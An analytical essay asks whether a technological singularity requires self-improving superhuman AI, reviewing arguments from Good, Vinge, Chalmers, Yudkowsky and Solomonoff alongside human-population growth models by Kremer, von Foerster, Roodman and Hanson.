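# Does a technological singularity need self-improving superhuman AI, or could human-driven progress produce it?

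## The question and its terms

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that nobody living before it can foresee what comes after. People who expect one mostly base this on a long acceleration in progress. Tools help people make better tools, each round goes a little faster than the last, and a graph of progress against time bends upward. Some expect the curve to end in a sudden, very steep rise, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick called the Spike after the shape it would make on the graph.

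A rise like that needs a cause, and Broderick wanted to know what motor would drive technology up the last part of the curve. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, admitted that extending a present trend into the future is "nothing but guesswork and faith". Computer chips grew faster for decades because companies paid clever people to make them faster. A much steeper climb would need something else, or a great deal more of the same. His candidates were:

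- self-improving AI, a program that reaches human level and then goes to work on its own design
- augmented brains, meaning people with biologically or electronically improved minds
- uploaded minds, which are working copies of particular human brains run on computers
- networks that join people and computers closely enough to act as one system
- nanotechnology, machinery that builds things to order out of molecules
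- biotechnology, or command of living matter from the DNA up

Only self-improving AI fits the usual picture of the singularity. An augmented brain is still a human brain, and an uploaded mind might be no smarter than the original. Nanotechnology and biotechnology do not by themselves make anyone smarter, though Broderick thought advanced AI might well depend on one or the other.

The two candidates can also operate in sequence. Broderick quotes Daniel Clemmensen, who expected a spike soon and attributed the climb towards it to more trained scientists and to inventions, such as the printing press and the computer, that let each brain work better. Each such invention is a threshold that raises the growth rate. At the last threshold, people and the Internet merge into a system that can rewrite itself, and new thresholds then arrive in rapid succession. (Broderick's date for this was "maybe around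 2006".) Humans drive nearly the whole climb in Clemmensen's account, and the dispute is over whether something more than human is needed to complete it.

### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a talk with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. His one-sentence account does not mention thinking machines or make clear whether the phrase was von Neumann's or his own.

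Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, popularized the modern use of the word "singularity." In a 2001 interview quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he said he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published a short piece on it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. His web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists that piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." In it, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, which outsiders cannot see into.

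Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) said in *Technological Singularity* that the creation of minds with greater-than-human intelligence would cause the singularity. He said he would be surprised if such minds were created before 2005 or after 2030. He knew Ulam's sentence but thought that von Neumann had meant "normal progress" carried very far, not the creation of superhuman minds. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

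The two men most often credited with the idea of a singularity disagree about whether it requires a superhuman mind. Vinge defines the singularity as the arrival of such a mind, but von Neumann's version, if Vinge read him correctly, does not need one.

### Three schools

Later writers added meanings until the word "singularity" became hard to use. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine. One is the point at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of a spike. Sandberg noted that Vinge's essay uses several of these meanings at once.

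The most useful classification is a coarser one from a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described three schools of thought about the singularity. He gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The school's strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, according to LessWrong, a forum and wiki about reasoning and AI.

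Vinge advocates the event horizon view, which holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it does.

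The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that intelligence would run away if each improvement led, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, just as a pile of uranium runs away when each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission.

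Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support each other but the strong ones contradict each other. Suppose someone makes a prediction for 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, past the invention of smarter-than-human AI. The event horizon claim rules this out because it would require predicting what a superhuman mind would do. The intelligence explosion claim also rules it out, because progress driven by smarter minds would no longer follow the old curve.

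Superhuman minds also play a different role in each school. In accelerating change, they are one more product of a trend that was already under way without them. In the intelligence explosion, they drive the progress. In the event horizon, they make the future unpredictable however fast technology advances, even if the first such mind takes a century to build. Evidence that technology is speeding up therefore supports accelerating change but does little to support or weaken the other two.

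### What "requires" can mean

Does a singularity *require* minds greater than ours? There are at least three ways to take the word.

The answer can depend on the definition. If the singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, as Vinge defines it, then it requires such intelligence by definition, and human-driven progress, however fast, would produce only a glut of technology, not a singularity. No experiment could count against this conclusion, so it is a weak basis for an answer. Vinge's definition is also broader than people tend to remember. He allowed four sources of superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The last three involve people, so the definition requires something smarter than present humans, but not necessarily AI.

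Superhuman AI may also be needed as a cause, if human researchers, however numerous and well equipped, could never advance technology fast enough without it. This is a claim about how research works, and it could be false. Someone could accept Vinge's definition, reject the causal claim, and expect a human-driven spike in progress that would not count as a singularity under that definition.

A singularity can also be defined by the limits of human understanding. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points, the second being that superhuman minds would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In the 2001 interview, he explained that this was because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. Vinge understood von Neumann to expect an unknowable future too, but one caused by technical progress itself rather than by superhuman minds.

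The answer can differ from one sense to another. A person might think that ordinary scientists with good computers could produce a spike, and that the world after it would still be intelligible because people had made it. Evidence can do most to settle the question in its causal sense.

### Superintelligent and self-improving

The phrase "self-improving superhuman AI" combines two properties, either of which can occur without the other. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which in turn helps to build still better AI. By 2026, companies were also combining the two in their advertising. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes a firm named Recursive that presents itself as a pioneer of "safe, self-improving superintelligence".

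AI systems can already improve themselves in small ways without being superintelligent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a coding agent (a program that writes software) that revised the code organising its own work and then scored better on benchmarks.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: bigger systems of the present kind, new kinds of AI, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. The first three do not depend on recursive improvement. Sandberg describes an even simpler case, which he traces to Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence grows at a constant rate from a very low start. Because the range between a dull human and a brilliant one is narrow, the machines would look hopeless for a long time, then pass through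 the human range and beyond it. To the people watching, this would feel like an explosion, even though growth had not sped up.

Definitions of the loop also vary in how much they include. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes a loop that runs through people, AI agents, automated tests and hardware, rather than a single program rewriting itself. Under such definitions, human-driven progress and self-improving AI can occur together, as when engineers use one model to help write the next.

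An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even real gains in a system's ability to improve AI, over a limited number of generations, do not imply sustained acceleration. Some definitions also settle the question of this report in advance. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Anyone who adopts these definitions has already accepted that only recursive self-improvement can produce a singularity.

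### The shapes of growth

"Accelerating" covers several kinds of growth, and the differences between them are large. Most models start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology, or of some capability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r fixes how much a higher level helps with further progress: when A doubles, the speed of progress is multiplied by 2^r. (The "returns to research" that economists also write as r is a related but different number.)

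If r is 0, progress runs at a constant speed and A grows linearly. If r is between 0 and 1, each doubling of A raises the speed but less than doubles it, so A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. If r is 1, each doubling of A doubles the speed, so A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If r is above 1, each doubling of A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage rate rises too. Growth is then hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

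If k = 0.01, time is measured in years, and A starts at 1, all three curves below have the same initial slope.

| Year | r = ½ | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The hyperbolic column comes from solving dA/dt = 0.01A², which gives A = 100/(100 − t). Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on. These times add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single century. In year 99, the hyperbola reaches 100, while the exponential is only at about 2.7.

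The result is very different when the exponent is only slightly above 1. With r = 1.1 and everything else the same, A reaches 2.87 in year 100, close to the exponential's 2.72, and does not become infinite until year 1000. A century of rough data could easily fail to show which curve the world was following.

Growth can also outrun every exponential without ever becoming vertical. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log(A), where the percentage growth rate rises forever but A stays finite at every date. Sandberg reports two similar equations from the roboticist Hans Moravec's work, in which just squaring the logarithm turns endless fast growth into growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord adds that a truly vertical rise physically requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero.

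Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, and some economists have rejected every model with r above 1 for this reason. Sandberg thinks that goes too far, since it assumes a model must hold for all time. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take as signs of where the theory stops applying. Similarly, a hyperbola could describe a few decades of progress very well and then fail. Clemmensen likewise said that his steepening curve was "not actually a mathematical singularity", only so fast that the difference would not matter. Growth can therefore form a spike without reaching infinity, but it must be faster than exponential, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time, however dramatic it looks on a graph.

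The equation applies whether humans or machines do the research. An exponent above 1 might come from machines that redesign themselves or from a growing human population with a growing stock of ideas.

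## The case for self-improving superhuman minds

Research can keep speeding up if its product also does research. Good set out this idea, which underlies the intelligence explosion, in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", as today's leading AI systems do, and that someone would build it by 2000, but nobody did.

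### The missing step

Good's central argument takes up one short paragraph. In numbered steps, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.
5. So there is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

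The fourth step is not in Good's paragraph, and the fifth does not follow without it. Good did expect the process to repeat, since he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. But repetition is not enough, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, its successor is 5% more intelligent again, the next 2.5%, and so on. Even if the series never ended, no machine in it would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the humans who started it.

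Those shrinking percentages come from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity* (2010), he restated Good's argument as three premises so that an opponent could see exactly what to deny. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Second, if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the cleverest human. Third, if that exists, there will soon be superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. All three premises carry the condition that nothing stops the process, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed.

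The support for the third premise includes the step missing from Good's argument, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives one reason to doubt it. The ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

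However, the thesis only has to hold for one family of designs, and only for long enough to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10% would reach it from human level. Chalmers notes that the series could start with a system well below human level overall, rather than Good's ultraintelligent machine, provided the system was good enough at designing its successor. On this view, a superhuman mind need not exist beforehand, because the series itself would produce one.

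What counts as a "10% gain in intelligence" depends on the scale, so an argument that works on one scale can fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore offers a version of the argument that does not refer to intelligence. It requires only an ability that helps to create more of itself, perhaps programming, and a second ability that increases with it. To predict a spike in technology, the argument must also assume, plausibly, that the second ability is skill at science and engineering.

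Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't establish a spike. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and for the later steps to be quick, he also has to assume that machines more intelligent than people will run on much faster hardware.

### Extending a method and repeating it

Chalmers expects AI to go past the human level because of the methods people might use to create it. He calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result.

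Biological reproduction is the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, meaning that improving the method may not produce greater intelligence. People can repeat it to get more people, but getting better at it does not make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain accuracy a better copy of a brain is still only a copy of that brain. In machine learning, by contrast, engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer to get a more capable system. Chalmers expects human-level AI to come from an extendible method, or from something like emulation that would help researchers find one.

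He also considers that there may be no easy path from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or that our ability to create intelligence may run out at exactly our own level. Either is possible, but would be a remarkable coincidence.

### Reinvesting intelligence

Chalmers shows where the argument needs support but offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky (2013) tries to supply some in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He starts from the fact that agriculture, science and the computer all came from human brains of roughly the same design. People reinvested the gains in tools, schools and more people, but they had no way to reinvest them in larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental machinery.

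An AI could use the results of its thinking to build a better thinker, which Yudkowsky calls cognitive reinvestment. The mind producing the progress would then improve along with what it produces. He argues that past growth rates describe only what a fixed kind of mind achieved.

The effect of self-improvement depends on how much further improvement each gain in intelligence produces. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If the equivalent k for intelligence is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and the process fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, growth is steady and exponential, like that of the world economy. He expects an explosion if k is well above 1 and each gain quickly leads to the next.

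How quickly each step triggers the next matters as much as k, the average number of further steps it triggers. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Without the small share of neutrons that arrived late, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI to start by improving its own software and renting computers, which it can do quickly, and to leave new chip factories for later. A gain of 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year.

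### Evidence from human evolution

In 2013, nobody had observed a mind redesigning itself, so Yudkowsky looked at natural selection, the one process known to have produced human-level intelligence. It improved our ancestors' brains through small random changes, without foresight. If each improvement had made the next one much harder, progress should have slowed drastically, but the fossil record shows no such slowdown. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*.

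Those are three convenient markers, as Yudkowsky admits, and nobody can say how much cleverer each species was than the last. His argument from brain size is better. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with fewer neurons. If extra thinking brought little benefit, or extra neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink and free the energy for something else. The brains of our ancestors grew instead, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So both extra thinking and extra neurons must have kept paying for most of that time. (They may have stopped since, given that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.)

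Yudkowsky uses population genetics to answer the objection that much stronger selection for intelligence could have hidden a growing difficulty in improving it. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it does. An advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000 gives a 6% chance and 875 generations. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to 87,500 generations. That is nearly two million years, roughly the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen that sharply, human brains would hardly have evolved further.

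This is decent evidence against steeply diminishing returns in evolution, but weaker evidence about AI. Selection favors intelligence only when it leads to more offspring, and Yudkowsky concedes that competition for mates could have disproportionately rewarded slightly cleverer people. Much of our advantage over chimpanzees may also come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations and which a species can acquire only once. Yudkowsky responds that we may have barely begun to share knowledge, since people still cannot pass a complete skill from one person to another, as computers can.

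There is also a gap between "returns did not diminish" and "returns would explode". Evolution pushed on brains from outside, while a self-improving AI would supply its own push, which would grow stronger as the AI did. Yudkowsky calls this folding the curve in on itself. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows what it can do. Let intelligence I depend on total past effort E as I = E^p, and let the AI's effort per unit of time equal its intelligence, so that dE/dt = I. Then:

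dI/dt = p × I^(2 − 1/p)

This is the standard growth equation again, with an exponent of 2 − 1/p. If p is ½, so that returns diminish, the exponent is 0 and the AI improves at a constant speed. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is 1.2, the exponent is about 1.17 and growth is hyperbolic.

Yudkowsky thinks the record of brain sizes looks like a straight line or something a little steeper, and accepts that rising selection pressure could explain the extra steepness. That leaves p at about 1, so the fossils fit exponential growth at machine speed but don't show that growth would be faster than exponential. People living through a switch from slow to very fast exponential growth might not care whether it was faster than exponential. But intelligence has no natural unit, so no particular value of p deserves much weight.

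Yudkowsky also expects large gains because human brains are badly designed for much of what people now do with them. They evolved partly to make bows and arrows and outwit other humans, but we use them to write software. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He sees no reason why improving a mind should suddenly become much harder just past the level that evolution happened to reach.

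### Doublings that get shorter

AI could speed up its own development by running faster, without becoming smarter. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, as distinct from an intelligence explosion, and quotes a short argument for it that Yudkowsky published in 1996.

Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and human-level AIs take over that work. After two years, the AIs run on computers that are twice as fast, so they can do two years' work in one. The next doubling therefore takes a year, then six months, then three months.

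2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

If the first doubling of AI speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. For this to happen, AIs must do all the work, and every part of the cycle, including building factories, must speed up too. Each doubling must also take the same amount of thinking as the last. If each took 50% more thinking than the last, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each took twice as much, every doubling would take two years and growth would only be exponential. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

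The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked out a fuller model eleven years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined AI researchers that become cheaper, and therefore more numerous. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once the artificial ones matched the humans in number, the cost would halve every two years. His equations are:

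dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the whole research community, counting the human community as 1, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. R is yearly spending on AI researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones. A is about 0.173, so the cost of computing power halves every four years when humans work alone.

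The first equation turns cheap computing into more researchers, and the second turns more researchers into cheaper computing. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving the equations exactly gives slightly shorter times: 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) So spending a hundred times less delays the date less than fivefold. With R = 0.1, the exact solution goes like this:

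| Years from start | Size of research community | Time for computing cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | infinite | zero |

Solomonoff did not believe the bottom row and instead estimated at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years. He compared this to a century of science, from relativity to the laser, happening in one year.

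Solomonoff makes strong assumptions. He assumes that each halving of computing's cost takes the same amount of research, however many came before, and that researchers get the cheaper machines at once. Computing must also keep getting cheaper. In the past that had required entirely new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and Solomonoff admitted that he had only faith that more would be discovered.

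No researcher in these equations is smarter than a human. The acceleration comes from falling prices and a growing number of researchers, so the model supports the case for self-improvement much better than the case for superhuman intelligence. But Solomonoff wrote in an afterthought that a single machine with the capacity of many scientists would achieve much more than the same scientists working separately, because people can share ideas only through the narrow channel of speech and writing.

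### Why people cannot run the same loop

Human engineers already use computers to design better computers, which is a kind of feedback loop. In his essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considers how strong this loop is by imagining that engineers at the chipmaker Intel had computers ten years older than their current ones, or sealed computers from ten years in the future. He thought the pace of chip improvement would change by far less than the computers differ, because better machines help the engineers but the engineers still think with the same brains.

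People who hold this view argue that several obstacles keep humans from repeatedly using their intelligence to improve that intelligence. People cannot inspect or rewrite their own brains, so a mathematician can prove a theorem about correct reasoning and still not reason that way. Neurons are also slow. Each needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing, and Yudkowsky estimates that the brain can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps per second, while a processor can perform billions. Brain size is limited too, because a brain three times the usual volume would not fit through the birth canal.

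Human scientists also take decades to raise and train, and each new one has to start from nothing. Solomonoff pointed out that training the first machine may be very expensive, but the second costs little because its owner can copy the first one's memory.

These obstacles are real, but not all of them are reasons to think a singularity needs superhuman AI. A machine of human intelligence would benefit just as much from being copied and run faster. The argument from opacity is also weaker now. Yudkowsky pictured an AI that understands and rewrites its own code, but today's leading systems are huge neural networks whose learned connections are nearly as hard to read as a brain's. Their advantage over us is that engineers or other AIs can copy them, alter them, test the results and discard the failures, a process more like very fast breeding than introspection.

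The obstacles also apply to people as they are now. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute granted that people with brain-computer interfaces might use their added intelligence to design better interfaces. Chalmers agrees that enhanced brains could begin an intelligence explosion, but expects any biological core to soon hold them back.

### Superhuman AI by ordinary research

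Yudkowsky has since given up part of the case. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he acknowledged that his arguments for a sudden leap in AI, made in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, had mostly concerned self-improvement. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In about two years, Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than they did. Human engineers, rather than the programs themselves, improved and simplified the design, and that was enough to produce something that looked like the leap he had predicted.

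Go is a narrow game, but he came to think the point might hold more widely. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, he now believes ordinary improvement by humans may produce leaps in ability big enough to get there before recursive self-improvement does.

So self-improvement may not be necessary for creating superhuman AI, but it could still be necessary for a spike in progress. In his 1993 essay, reprinted as *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge argues that progress will become much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that those minds may then create still more intelligent ones on an even shorter time scale.

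Only the second effect involves self-improvement. An AI that never changed its own design might still do in a year the physics, medicine and engineering that would take humans decades, and a jump of that size could count as a spike. But technology would then advance at that higher rate, without accelerating further, until somebody built a better AI. If only humans did that work, the next jump would come only as fast as human research allowed.

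If a company had an AI better than its staff at all intellectual work, the AI would by definition be better at AI research too. The company would have to deliberately forbid using it for that research to prevent self-improvement. Self-improvement therefore looks more like the first thing owners would do with superhuman AI than a precondition for creating it.

The remaining, narrower claim is that something other than present-day humans must improve the researchers if progress is to keep accelerating beyond the pace that human thought allows. This claim still depends on Good's missing step, and it leaves open whether the new researchers must be smarter than people or, as in Solomonoff's equations, only cheaper and more numerous. It also assumes that human research cannot accelerate for long on its own, although the number of people available to do it grew for most of history.

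## The case from human population and shared knowledge

People can speed up progress without getting any smarter if progress also produces more people. For most of history it did. The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this feedback loop, which has four steps:

1. Every person has some small chance of inventing something useful, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions.
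2. Each invention can spread to everybody.
3. With better inventions, the same land yields more food.
4. The extra food keeps more people alive, and the population grows until the average person is about as poor as before.

The larger population then makes still more inventions. The loop depends heavily on step 2. Two farmers cannot plough with the same ox at once, but any number of them can copy a better plough, which is why economists call ideas "nonrival".

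A bacterial population with unlimited food grows exponentially, because twice as many bacteria have twice as many offspring. The human population in Kremer's model grows faster than exponentially, because twice as many people also invent twice as fast. The food supply then grows at twice the percentage rate, and the population grows with it.

In symbols, let p be population and A the level of technology. Land is fixed, so output is A × p^α, where α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. If income per person always returns to bare subsistence, population is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Technology grows at the percentage rate g × p, where g is the inventiveness of one person. Putting these together gives:

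dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)] × p²

This is hyperbolic growth. Since g is a constant, nobody in the model is any cleverer than their ancestors.

### Infinity on a Friday

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had fitted a curve of this kind to real population figures 33 years earlier. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that most animals compete with each other for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can talk, and therefore cooperate. The more of them there are, the better they can feed and protect themselves, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. The engineers let the growth rate rise with population and arrived at this formula:

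N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

In the formula, N is the world's population in year t, and t₀ is the date when N becomes infinite. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fits the formula to 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7%. The date in the title is t₀ converted to a calendar day, 87% of the way through 2026.

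With these constants, each doubling of the population takes about half the time left until t₀. Von Foerster and colleagues joked that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date of doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

They did not expect an infinite number of people. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster wanted to draw attention to where accelerating growth leads. The paper recommends a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding population steady, and mentions heavy taxes on families with more than two children. (Von Foerster had three, as TIME pointed out.)

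Population eventually fell far below the formula's values. The table compares those values with the estimates in Kremer's paper, which run to 1990, and with the actual population in 2025.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2025 | 96 | about 8.2 |

For 30 years, the real population stayed ahead of the formula's curve, which rises to infinity. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, but that figures up to 2010 no longer supported the formula. By 2025, the formula's figure was too high by a factor of nearly 12. Even with t₀ moved to 2032,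 the latest date within the margin of error, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025.

### Islands after the ice age

Many rising quantities can be made to fit a curve, so a good fit does not prove that population caused the acceleration. Kremer tested the idea in two ways.

He first checked whether larger populations had grown faster, using estimates that go back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year. Over the whole period, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth.

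However, this doesn't show the direction of causation. If technology had sped up for some unrelated reason, population would have grown with it in the same way. To separate the two explanations, Kremer compared isolated regions of different sizes. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If they all started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

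| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

By 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, but were behind the Old World. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

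Kremer calculated that if size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Those odds overstate the evidence for an effect of population because they assume that every order is otherwise equally likely. Large regions also contain more kinds of climate and more wild species that people can domesticate, and either could have produced the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect.

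Kremer's model matches the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To match the Old World's density, he had to make population's effect on growth about six times as strong as his worldwide figures suggested. Even then, the predicted density for the Americas was about 0.056 people per square kilometre, a sixth of the estimated density. He blamed poor estimates and differences in land quality, among other things, but said his simple equations might also be at fault.

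I find the evidence from the islands more persuasive than the growth curve, because a trend independent of population size would not explain why Tasmania fell behind. But five regions are a small sample, and the test shows only that population size mattered, not that growth was exactly hyperbolic.

### One curve or several eras

Population stopped being a good measure of human capability once people began getting richer as well as more numerous. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) therefore used the value of everything the world produces. His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

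He illustrates the loop with an economy that has one unit each of workers, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. With four times as much to invest, each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. That triples all four, and output rises ninefold to 36. By the same rule, output reaches 1,764 in the next generation.

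Roodman's statistical model adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, to growth that can speed up as the economy gets larger. The model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output when fitted to the whole series, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable, not as a forecast. The time inventions take to spread would alone prevent a vertical rise. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

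The model also fits some periods poorly. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths that the model generated from earlier data, and growth was again unusually fast up to 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. If growth followed a smooth curve with random shocks, the model should not miss in the same direction several times in a row.

Those misses are easier to explain if history consists of separate eras. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) proposed three eras, each with its own steady doubling time. In his preferred version, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is moving towards doubling every 6.3 years under industry. His curves missed the data by an average of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But his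 curves had eight adjustable constants, far more than a simple hyperbola needs, so they were bound to fit better.

In Hanson's reading, growth jumps when people find a new way of running the economy, but does not accelerate within an era. People may not find another such way. He calculates that if they do, and the jump is as large as the earlier ones, the economy could double every one to two and a half weeks. He suggests that computers that replace most human labour could cause such a jump.

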